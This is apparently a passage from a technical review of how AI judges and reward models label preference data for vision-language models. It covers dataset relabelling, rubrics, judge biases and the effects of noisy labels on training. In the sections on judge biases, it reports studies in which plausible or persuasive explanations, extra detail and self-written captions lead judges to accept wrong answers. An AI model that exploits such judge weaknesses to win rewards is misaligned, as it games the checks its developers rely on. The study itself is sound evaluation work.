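*DT2IT-MRM* also used its reward model to clean five existing datasets: RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF. Several reward models scored both responses in every pair, and their combined margin estimated how much better the chosen response was than the rejected one. A negative margin meant that the models scored the rejected response higher overall. *DT2IT-MRM* then reversed the labels for the half of these pairs with the most negative margins.

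The team then checked every pair with its own reward model. It kept the pairs whose label matched the model's ranking and sent the others to several vision-language models, which compared each pair's responses in both orders. The majority verdict became the new label, and tied pairs were dropped. The team trained a new reward model on the result, used it to check all the data again, and repeated the cycle once with the remaining datasets.

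Most of the change came from relabelling, since the total fell only from 942,000 pairs to 929,000. The table shows, in percent, how the cleaning affected reward models trained on the data.

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own pairs (470,000) | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| With older datasets, uncleaned (942,000) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 |
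| With older datasets, cleaned (929,000) | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

Adding the uncleaned pairs lowered accuracy on the two larger benchmarks, so something in their labels or style must have been harmful. After cleaning, the pairs raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench but did not raise it on Multimodal RewardBench. On the small MM-RLHF benchmark, cleaning lowered accuracy by about six pairs out of 170. The models may have wrongly overruled some of the human labels in the MM-RLHF training pairs.

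The procedure is weakest when the reward model agrees with a wrong label, because those pairs are not checked again. Hard reasoning tasks are likely to produce many such pairs, along with correct labels that a vote of reward models would reverse.

The final dataset also contains human preferences. It includes the human-labelled pairs in MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle, and 133,000 pairs made from people's choices between two generated images. The team turned each choice into a question about which image is better, with "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and its opposite as the two responses.

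### Reward-model scores in 2026

The team also trained reward models on its 337,000 graded pairs alone and compared them with models trained on the same number of pairs from older datasets. Each cell lists the accuracy of the model trained on the older dataset, then that of the model trained on the new pairs.

| Older dataset | Pairs used | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
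| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 79.1 |
| MMPR, version 1.2 | 337,000 | 70.9 / 77.7 | 64.4 / 78.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 77.9 / 76.3 | 71.9 / 79.1 |
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 51.2 / 75.9 | 75.7 / 78.0 |

The lead over MMPR suggests that graded labels produce better reward models than labels from answer matching. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the responses, and GPT-5.2 is a much stronger grader than any model available when VLFeedback appeared. The number of pairs mattered less, as increasing the new pairs from 50,000 to 337,000 raised accuracy over all three benchmarks from 77.5% to 78.7%.

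With all 929,000 pairs, the reward model scored 83.5% on VL-RewardBench. The next table compares it with other judges.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM (8B) | 63.0 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| BaseReward (7B) | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward (7B) | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |

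Hallucination pairs account for most of DT2IT-MRM's lead over GPT-5.2. DT2IT-MRM was trained on cleaned versions of datasets that supplied many of those pairs, although the team removed overlapping samples. The two models score about the same on reasoning, so training on reference-graded labels produced a small judge about as good as the grader working without a reference. The reasoning score of 76.7% is based on 318 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 81%. On Multimodal RewardBench, DT2IT-MRM beat GPT-5.2 in mathematics (87.0% against 78.2%) but was close to chance in coding, at 52.6%.

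BaseReward's higher reasoning score is doubtful. Its three category scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each, average about 86%, but the reported score for all pairs is 82.2%. *DT2IT-MRM* reports this inconsistency, which couldn't be resolved because the model isn't public. It also reports that the original test of another judge, R1-Reward, always showed the chosen response first. Qiu and colleagues list R1-Reward at 71.9%, but it scored 50.8% in *DT2IT-MRM*'s retest, partly because its output often fell into loops that hid the verdict.

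Some commercial models score as high without special training. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% for GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for Claude 4.6 Opus. They caution that Gemini may have seen the benchmark in training. These figures date from April 2026, so newer models may well do better.

High scores also don't prove that a judge uses the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* points out that in curated pairs the visually correct response is usually also the more fluent one. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, the best model the paper cites scores 75–80%, while people score above 90%.

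### Rubrics written for each question

A reference answer gives the final result a solution should reach, while a rubric, or marking checklist, can also state what the solution should get right along the way. Yu, Hong and colleagues had advanced models write a rubric for each question, then merged drafts from several models to reduce the effect of any one model's misreading. They gave the models the human answer to a question when it was trustworthy, and left out recorded answers that were unreliable.

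Each item has a criterion, a reference value and a weight from 1 to 3, and counts as either essential or additional. A judge gives each response 0, 0.5 or 1 per item. The judge does this three times, and the median becomes the score sₖ for item k:

total = Σₖ wₖ × sₖ

A rubric for the triangle problem might look like this.

| Criterion | Type and weight | Exterior-angle solution | Equal-sides guess | 30° misreading |
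|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 110° as the exterior angle at C | Essential, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 70° as the angle at B | Essential, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Justifies the calculation | Additional, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads 40° as the angle at A | Additional, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 9 | 4 | 1 |

A chosen response must have full marks on the essential items, with at most one partial mark. A rejected response must fail at least one essential item or get partial marks on two, and its total must be at least 5 points lower than the chosen response's. The exterior-angle solution can therefore form a pair with either of the others. The lucky guess can only be a rejected response, even though it matches the answer key. This depends on the rubric writer having anticipated lucky guesses. If only the final answer were essential, the guess could be a chosen response.

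Yu, Hong and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question, all from the model they intended to train. They then took up to four valid pairs per question, choosing those with the largest margins and using no response more than twice.

Rubrics helped a smaller judge on VL-RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored 65.5% with a plain prompt, 60.2% when it reasoned step by step first, and 73.5% with rubrics. The slightly larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 72.5% with rubrics. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, another benchmark, rubrics lowered both models' accuracy.

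The researchers then trained the 30-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs from three question sets, labelled either by rubric or by final answer.

| Training | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (multi-step reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Pairs labelled by final answer | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Pairs labelled by rubric | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

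Training on preference labels based on final answers made the model worse on all three tests, although similar labels had helped InternVL2-8B. One likely reason is that Yu, Hong and colleagues used plain DPO, which had produced gibberish in the MMPR experiments until the researchers added other terms to the loss. The rubric procedure also rejects chosen responses that repeat themselves or mix languages, so some of its advantage could come from these filters, which a developer could also apply to pairs labelled by final answer.

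On a broader in-house benchmark, training with rubrics raised the model's average from 59.5 to 61.0. Perception improved from 56.3 to 62.8, but reasoning barely changed, from 51.5 to 51.6. In the ablations, removing the rule about essential items had the largest effect, lowering the average to 58.4, below the untrained model. Choosing random pairs above the minimum margin, instead of those with the widest margins, lowered the average by only 0.3 points.

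The ablations don't test the median of three scores. Like a majority vote, a median helps little when the runs share their mistakes, and evidence from text tasks suggests that even different models often make the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded 92 cases that a specialised grading model had got wrong on a health benchmark. They repeated its error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. Three runs of one judge are likely to share even more mistakes, so the median mainly removes random variation.

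Some developers avoid repeated misreadings by hiding the image from the judge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, the judge compares an answer with the rubric and the reference and must accept the reference if they conflict. The judge can't misread the image itself, but it also can't catch a false claim about the image that the rubric doesn't cover.

Rubric quality therefore matters a great deal. Qiu and colleagues trained their reward model to write a rubric before each verdict. The model earned one reward if its own verdict was right and another if a second model reached the right verdict using the rubric. The second reward raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%. The rubrics also worked for other judges. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 43.3% with its own rubrics and 66.8% with the trained model's.

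Part of this gain may come from the rubric passing on the trained model's own choice between the responses. The model is given both responses before it writes the rubric, so it can include criteria that favour the one it prefers, and a judge that follows the rubric will then pick the same response. Yu, Hong and colleagues write their rubrics before sampling the responses to be labelled, which rules this out.

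## How model judges mislabel reasoning about images

A reference answer or a rubric narrows what a judge has to decide, but the judge still has to compare a written solution with a picture. Its score on VL-RewardBench shows how often it picks the wrong response, but not why. In several 2026 studies, researchers looked for causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the explanation, a visual detail or the order of the responses, and checking whether the verdict changed.

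### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of the questions correctly and 96 wrongly. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They rated each answer on its own and again with different explanations of roughly 80 to 100 words. These included the reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with the answer and a plain justification that it wrote afterwards.

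Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with a reasoning trace. Because they also rejected fewer right answers, their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would hardly notice that they were rejecting fewer wrong answers.

The table shows the percentage of answers that some of the judges rejected, first without an explanation and then with a plain justification.

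| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 → 67.7 | 9.5 → 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 → 38.5 | 22.6 → 16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 → 33.0 | 6.1 → 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 → 27.1 | 9.5 → 8.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 46.9 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 → 17.7 | 20.7 → 4.8 |
| Mean of all 14 | 42.4 → 29.7 | 23.3 → 12.6 |

A judge that rejects fewer answers of both kinds may have become worse at telling them apart, or it may simply have become more lenient. Cai and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which treats a verdict as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a threshold. Let R_wrong be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R_right the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal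 curve. Then

d′ = z(R_wrong) − z(R_right)

c = ½ × [z(R_wrong) + z(R_right)]

Here d′ measures how well the judge distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, and c is its threshold. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

Without explanations, Gemma 3-12B rejected 45 of the 96 wrong answers and 24 of the 84 right ones. The z values are −0.08 and −0.57, so d′ is 0.49 and c is −0.32. With plain justifications, it rejected 21 wrong answers and nine right ones. The z values become −0.78 and −1.24, so d′ is 0.47 and c is −1.01. The judge told right from wrong about as well as before, but its threshold for accepting an answer fell by 0.69.

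Most of the other judges changed in the same direction. On average, c fell by 0.39 with plain justifications and by 0.45 with reasoning traces, while d′ didn't clearly change.

Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the traces with 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to threats. On average, this lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about as much as the plain justification did. The effect depended on whether the text supported the answer. Generic text that mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any made the judges very slightly stricter. A trace taken from another question made them much stricter, and they rejected 54% of the right answers. The judges therefore check whether an explanation fits the answer more reliably than they check whether it fits the image.

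Judges are somewhat harder to mislead when they know the answer. On 70 easier questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers given without an explanation and about 77% of those given with a persuasive one. Visual evidence can also mislead judges. In a separate test on finding objects in photographs, they rejected 73.0% of wrong answers given alone, 57.5% of those given with a plain justification, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the wrongly named object.

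### Judges that resisted, and what the remedies achieved

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. The content of the explanations hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose threshold moved by the same small amount for real justifications and generic filler. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with filler, so the information in the explanations can't be the whole reason. On the object-finding test, however, the share of wrong answers Luna rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8%.

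Cai and colleagues ran each commercial judge at its lowest reasoning setting, so these figures may understate what these models can do. Even when six open judges reasoned step by step before giving their verdicts, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 8 to 14 points out of 100.

The remedies were single sentences added to the prompt. The table gives averages for ten judges that saw persuasive explanations.

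| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Explanation, no remedy | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4 | 14.3 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 |

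The instruction to be conservative worked best, but two Gemma models account for about three quarters of the gain. It added only two points on average for the other eight judges. It mostly moved the threshold for accepting an answer back up. Gemma 3-12B went from rejecting 25.8% of wrong answers and 9.8% of right ones to rejecting 48.5% and 24.8%, close to its rates without any explanation.

### What this means for labelling pairs

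In preference labelling for reasoning tasks, every response includes a reasoning trace, so the judge is always in the condition where judges are more lenient. This matters most when a pipeline scores responses one at a time and uses the absolute score, as the rubric method of Yu, Hong and colleagues does, because a lenient judge would accept more wrong solutions.

The effect on comparisons is less clear because Cai and colleagues always showed the judge a single response, even when they tested numerical scales, longer conversations and instructions to weigh several criteria.

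A more lenient threshold shouldn't by itself reverse the order of a pair. It mostly creates ties when a judge accepts or rejects each response separately and the label goes to the accepted one if the verdicts differ. At the average rates without explanations, and assuming the two verdicts are independent, such a judge would label 46% of pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer, and 71% of those labels would be correct. At the rates with reasoning traces, it would label only 34% of these pairs, and 75% of the labels would be correct.

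This calculation assumes that both explanations are equally convincing. In a real pair, the wrong solution may have the clearer one. In the triangle problem, for example, the solution that misreads the 30° angle sets out each step, while the exterior-angle solution gives two terse lines. The results are also worrying in the test closest to real labelling, where Cai and colleagues merged the explanation and answer into a single response. Adding an explanation raised the scores of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100 and those of right answers by 17 to 18.5, so the gap between them narrowed by about three to four points.

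The experiment also counts any answer that matches the key as right. Since 70° is correct, an explanation that makes the guess about equal sides look sound would count as helping the judge.

### Seeing the image correctly and siding with the text

A judge that accepts a false claim about an image may have misread the image, or it may have read it correctly but not used that information. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for both causes. They took a correct response and had a model change only its visual details, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning intact. They counted an error when a judge scored the altered copy at least as high as the original, then asked the judge directly about the image. If it answered wrongly, they attributed the error to perception; if it answered correctly,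 they concluded that it had relied on the text of the response.

| Judge | Correct (%) | Misread the image (%) | Saw correctly, sided with the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Flex-Judge after retraining | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

More than half of each judge's errors were of the last type. In the triangle problem, a judge making this error would identify 110° as the exterior angle if asked, but still give full marks to a solution that treats it as the interior angle.

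The split is approximate. A direct question points the judge to a detail it may not have examined while grading, and the judge may also answer correctly by luck. Either way, better visual perception alone wouldn't fix these errors.

The judges were more than 80% accurate when the researchers damaged both the reasoning and the visual details, but accuracy fell by more than ten points when only the visual details were wrong. This fits the results for borrowed traces in the previous experiment. A judge can reject an incoherent response without looking at the image, but it has to check the image to catch a fluent misreading.

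Park and colleagues retrained Flex-Judge using about 3,000 chosen responses from MMPR. They made two worse copies of each response, one with false visual details and one with both false visual details and faulty reasoning, and had the judge rank all three versions. The judge received a reward of 1 for the correct order, 2/3 or 1/3 for a partly correct order, and 0 for the reverse order. Its error rate on altered responses fell from 23.5% to 14.3%.

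That improvement partly reflects practice on the same kind of test, since the judge was trained on altered copies and then tested on more of them. The evidence that altered pairs help is weaker on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of 14 tasks with human ratings. With 10,000 training examples each, ordinary MMPR pairs raised the correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.454, and altered pairs raised it to 0.458. Ranking three responses at once raised it to 0.476. Most of the gain therefore came from further training on preference pairs of any kind.

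Park and colleagues also say their judge is comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single responses, with an average correlation of 0.466 against 0.439. But the plain average of the retrained judge's 14 listed results is 0.350, while GPT-4o's matches its reported 0.439, so the two reported averages don't seem to use the same formula.

### Preferring the more informative answer

Many grading prompts ask for accuracy, helpfulness, depth and detail together. A judge can assess depth and detail from the text alone, but it needs the image to assess accuracy. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measured what happens when these criteria conflict. GPT-4o, working without the image, first marked which answer in each pair was more informative. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer or the other one, and defined

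informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they didn't. The difference, 59.0 points, is its bias toward the more informative answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points on the same benchmark and 31.6 points on VL-RewardBench.

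In one example, the question was about the name of a park, but the picture didn't show the name. One answer said so, and the other made up a name and claimed that it appeared on a bench. The judge preferred the made-up name, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image didn't show the name.

This is hard to see in the benchmark's overall scores because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of its pairs. GPT-4o scored 66.5% overall, but it would score about 56%, not far above guessing, if the two groups of pairs were the same size.

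The measure treats every human preference as a judgement about correctness. But people may sometimes have chosen the shorter or plainer answer because they liked it better, and a judge that disagreed would look biased even if it had overlooked nothing in the image. GPT-4o also classified answers as informative or not, so its score may be less comparable with the others.

Having the judge answer the question first and use its answer as a reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult group, but the judge also began to reject correct details that its own answer had left out. Zou and colleagues therefore developed BIRCH, in which the judge builds the reference from the candidate answers. It corrects whatever conflicts with the image in each one, merges the corrected versions, and compares the original answers with the result. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent.

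| Method | All pairs | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points, and roughly doubled the time per pair. It helped stronger models more, presumably because the judge has to find the mistakes itself. A judge that mistakes the 110° for an interior angle would "correct" the sound solution and then mark it down for differing from the corrected text. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer.

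### How much judges use the image

Zou and colleagues also removed the image altogether. Without it, six judges lost less than three points of accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and two of those six scored slightly higher. The largest loss on VL-RewardBench was four points.

Judges can use images, however. Cai and colleagues tested 11 judges and found that replacing the images with blank ones made them worse at telling right answers from wrong in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation. The difference probably comes from the material, since people preferred the more informative answer in most of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs.

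Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested how 26 models react when evidence is missing, using 1,804 samples with questions that they had revised to require the image. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers had removed or replaced part of the input. If the score was y before the change and y′ after it, the penalty was

penalty = max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1)

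A judge that lowers its score from 9 to 7 has a penalty of 2/8, or 0.25. If the evidence needed to verify a response has disappeared, the penalty should be close to 1.

| Judge | Image blacked out | Question and image removed | Image swapped for an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
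| o3 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Average of all settings tested | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.1 deducted only a fifth of the available points when it had neither the question nor the image and was in effect grading prose alone. The judges detected mismatched text far more easily. When the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one but kept the image, the average penalty was 0.98.

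A judge that must give a number may have no good way to mark a sample it can't assess. Lee and colleagues checked this by letting three judges answer "not applicable". The judges gave that answer on 7% to 26% of samples, but excluding those samples made the overall results slightly worse, so the forced score doesn't explain the problem.

Judges usually did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Reasoning raised the penalty for a blacked-out image from 0.11 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 0.54 to 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5, but Qwen3-VL-8B did worse overall with it. Prompts that made the judge inspect the question, image and response one by one slightly raised the overall reliability score, which averages nine tests. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

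For a developer, the large differences between models matter more than the average. These tests don't need human preference labels, because the correct reaction to a missing image is known in advance. A developer could run them on any judge before using it to label data.

### Favouring particular models

A judge may give its own responses high scores because it is biased or because the responses are good. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in image captioning. Twelve models each wrote one caption for each of 4,500 images, and all twelve scored every caption, both with and without human captions as references, producing about 1.3 million scores.

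The researchers first standardised each judge's average scores, subtracting the judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that strict and lenient judges became comparable. They then standardised the results again across the twelve judges for each caption writer. This removes differences in quality between writers, because good captions get high scores from every judge. The remaining score shows whether a judge rates a writer's captions higher than the other judges do.

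All twelve models favoured their own captions, with or without references. With references, self-preference scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, where the maximum with twelve judges is about 3.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that mistook a pile of wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their own averages.

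These numbers measure how unusual the score a judge gives itself is, not the size of the bias in points. If the other eleven judges agree closely about a writer, a small difference in raw scores can produce a large standardised difference.

Models also tended to favour others in their own family. Four models built on Qwen gave each other twelve scores, nine of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that reuse parts of its training data or design. Using another model from the same family as the judge is therefore a weak safeguard.

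Reference captions didn't reliably help either. They cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. A weighted panel of five models worked better. Its scores for the twelve writers ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, compared with 0.86 to 3.03 when the models scored themselves. The panel's agreement with people was about the same as GPT-4o's on one captioning benchmark and 2.5 points lower on another. But Koyama and colleagues learned the panel's weights from 26,382 human ratings, which a developer without human labels wouldn't have.

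Koyama and colleagues caution that they tested only captions. In a smaller test on broader material, Lee and colleagues also found that judges tended to score their own responses higher than those of two other models. It is therefore reasonable to expect some self-preference when judges score worked solutions, though nobody has measured how much.

The risk of bias is greatest when a judge compares its own response with another model's. GPT-4o drafted labels for VL-RewardBench, where up to two thirds of the possible pairs included one of its own responses. Taking both responses from the same model, as *DT2IT-MRM* mostly does, removes this problem because any preference for that model applies equally to both responses.

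### Position and length

Position bias is the easiest error to detect, since the tester only has to swap the order of the two responses and check whether the judge still prefers the same one. Lee and colleagues did this with five judges and found that some kept their preference much more often than others.

Swapping the order of the responses also works as a remedy for position bias. Suppose the difference in quality between two responses adds 0.5 to the input of the logistic function σ, and being shown first adds 1.0. The judge picks the better response with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, when it comes first, and σ(−0.5), or 38%, when it comes second. If the pipeline shows each pair once in random order, 60% of the labels will be correct.

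If it shows each pair in both orders and keeps only consistent verdicts, the position bonus cancels. The odds of a correct label are

e^(0.5 + 1.0) × e^(0.5 − 1.0) = e^(1.0)

or 73%, the same as for a judge with no position bias at all. The bias now costs pairs instead of accuracy, as 42% of pairs survive, compared with 53% for the unbiased judge. This assumes that the two verdicts share no other errors, such as a misreading of the diagram.

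Length is harder to deal with because a longer response may be better. Lee and colleagues had judges compare a response with a wordier version that meant the same, and found that length swayed the judges even more than position did. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o was 32.9 points more accurate when people preferred the longer answer than when they preferred the shorter one.

Matching responses by length removes length as a cue, but not the preference for informative answers. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the informativeness bias of four judges fell by 17% to 39% and remained between 26 and 46 points. VL-RewardBench's length rule therefore leaves much of this bias in place, as GPT-4o's verdict on the geopolitical map suggests.

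### What repeated voting can and can't remove

Asking a judge the same question several times averages out whatever varies between runs. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the variance between runs averaged 0.8 on the ten-point scale, which is a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Suppose a judge's average score is one point higher for the better of two responses than for the other. If the noise is normally distributed with that standard deviation, scoring each response once puts the pair in the wrong order about 21% of the time, and averaging five scores for each reduces this to 4%.

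Now suppose the worse response has a more plausible explanation or more detail, which adds two points to its score every time. On average, the judge now scores the worse response one point higher. A single scoring still gets the order right 21% of the time because of random noise, but five scorings combined get it right only 4% of the time, because combining them cancels most of that noise.

The shift caused by plausible explanations is another of these stable errors. Cai and colleagues set their eight open judges to always pick the most likely next word, so asking again would have returned essentially the same verdicts. All eight rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Judges' preferences for informative answers and for their own writing also persisted over thousands of comparisons or scores, where random variation would have averaged out.

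Voting across repeated runs usually corrects a misreading that a model makes occasionally, such as misreading a faint label in three runs out of ten, but not one it makes in most runs.

Correcting stable errors requires changing the judge's input or the judge. Reversing the order of the responses corrects for position bias because the bonus moves to the other response. Adding judges from other model families can weaken a preference for one model's writing, but it helps less with plausible explanations. These lowered the acceptance threshold of 12 of 14 judges from five families, so a panel would mostly share the same leniency.

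A judge's consistency is poor evidence that its labels are correct. In Lee and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-Critic-72B gave nearly identical scores in all three runs, but it deducted only a quarter of the available points when the image was unrelated to the response.

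## What wrong labels do to trained models and to benchmarks

Some wrong labels get through every check described so far, and developers then train or test models on them. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

### Random flips shrink the score gap

Suppose careful assessors would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a random share e of all labels ends up reversed. This share is the flip rate. The recorded label then favours A with probability

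p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term covers labels that favoured A and did not flip, and the second covers labels that favoured B and flipped to A. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, p′ is 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two responses is log(p / (1 − p)). A reward model that fits the flipped labels therefore learns a gap of 0.66 instead of 2.20. (The gap matches the probability here only by coincidence.)

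A still ranks above B. Rearranging the formula gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below 0.5, 1 − 2e is positive, so p′ stays on the same side of 0.5 as p. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses. The table shows the score gap for three pairs at different flip rates.

| True probability that A is better | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
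|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Wrong labels weaken the clearest preferences most. When 30% of labels are wrong, a near-certain preference looks only slightly stronger than a 90% one, which matters for any pipeline that selects pairs by the size of the gap. Smaller gaps are also harder to distinguish from chance, so the order can be recovered only if there are enough labels.

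### When the errors follow a pattern

The derivation uses the same e for every pair, but judges make more mistakes on some kinds of pair than on others. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of all pairs, and all its mistakes are among the one in eight pairs where the wrong solution is more detailed. It then mislabels 80% of those pairs. If p is 0.9, the recorded label for such a pair favours the right solution with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all pairs, that probability would be 82%.

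If an AI judge favors more detailed solutions, a model trained on its labels will learn to prefer the wrong solution whenever it is more detailed, and more data of the same kind will strengthen this preference. The loss doesn't distinguish the judge's bias from the intended goal, so the model learns both.

In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) treat style and length biases as noise in AI-made preference labels. To reduce these biases, they had a language model insert targeted errors into good responses while keeping the style and length similar. Training on the resulting 30,000 pairs improved models from three families.

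### A loss that corrects for random flips

If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct for it during training. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, combine the ordinary DPO loss L for the pair as recorded with the loss for the same pair in reverse order:

robust loss = [ (1 − e) × L(as recorded) − e × L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss that the correct label would have given. The same correction works for reward models. In the first example of the triangle problem, the penalty was 0.20 with the correct label and 1.70 with the reversed one. At e = 0.3, the corrected penalties are −0.92 and 2.83, respectively. Since 70% of labels are correct, the average is 0.7 × (−0.92) + 0.3 × 2.83 = 0.20, the same as the original penalty with the correct label.

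Robust DPO makes the loss vary more from pair to pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, it needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where e is the flip rate. That is about six times as many at a flip rate of 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

The method assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, below one half, which the researchers choose by cross-validation. If the errors follow a pattern, the correction can make the trained model worse. Setting the flip rate e to the detail-favouring judge's average error rate of 10% lowers the 26% in the affected group to (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 20%, so the trained model would prefer the wrong solution even more strongly.

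### Experiments with images

The closest multimodal work to a controlled test of wrong preference labels changed answer keys instead. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning on two tasks: finding the right element in a screenshot and naming a pet's breed. It replaced a set share of the correct answers with a random box elsewhere in the screenshot or another breed chosen at random. The table shows the trained model's accuracy, in percent.

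| Wrong answers in the training key | Screenshots | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| 0% | 82.2 | 70.7 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 68.8 |
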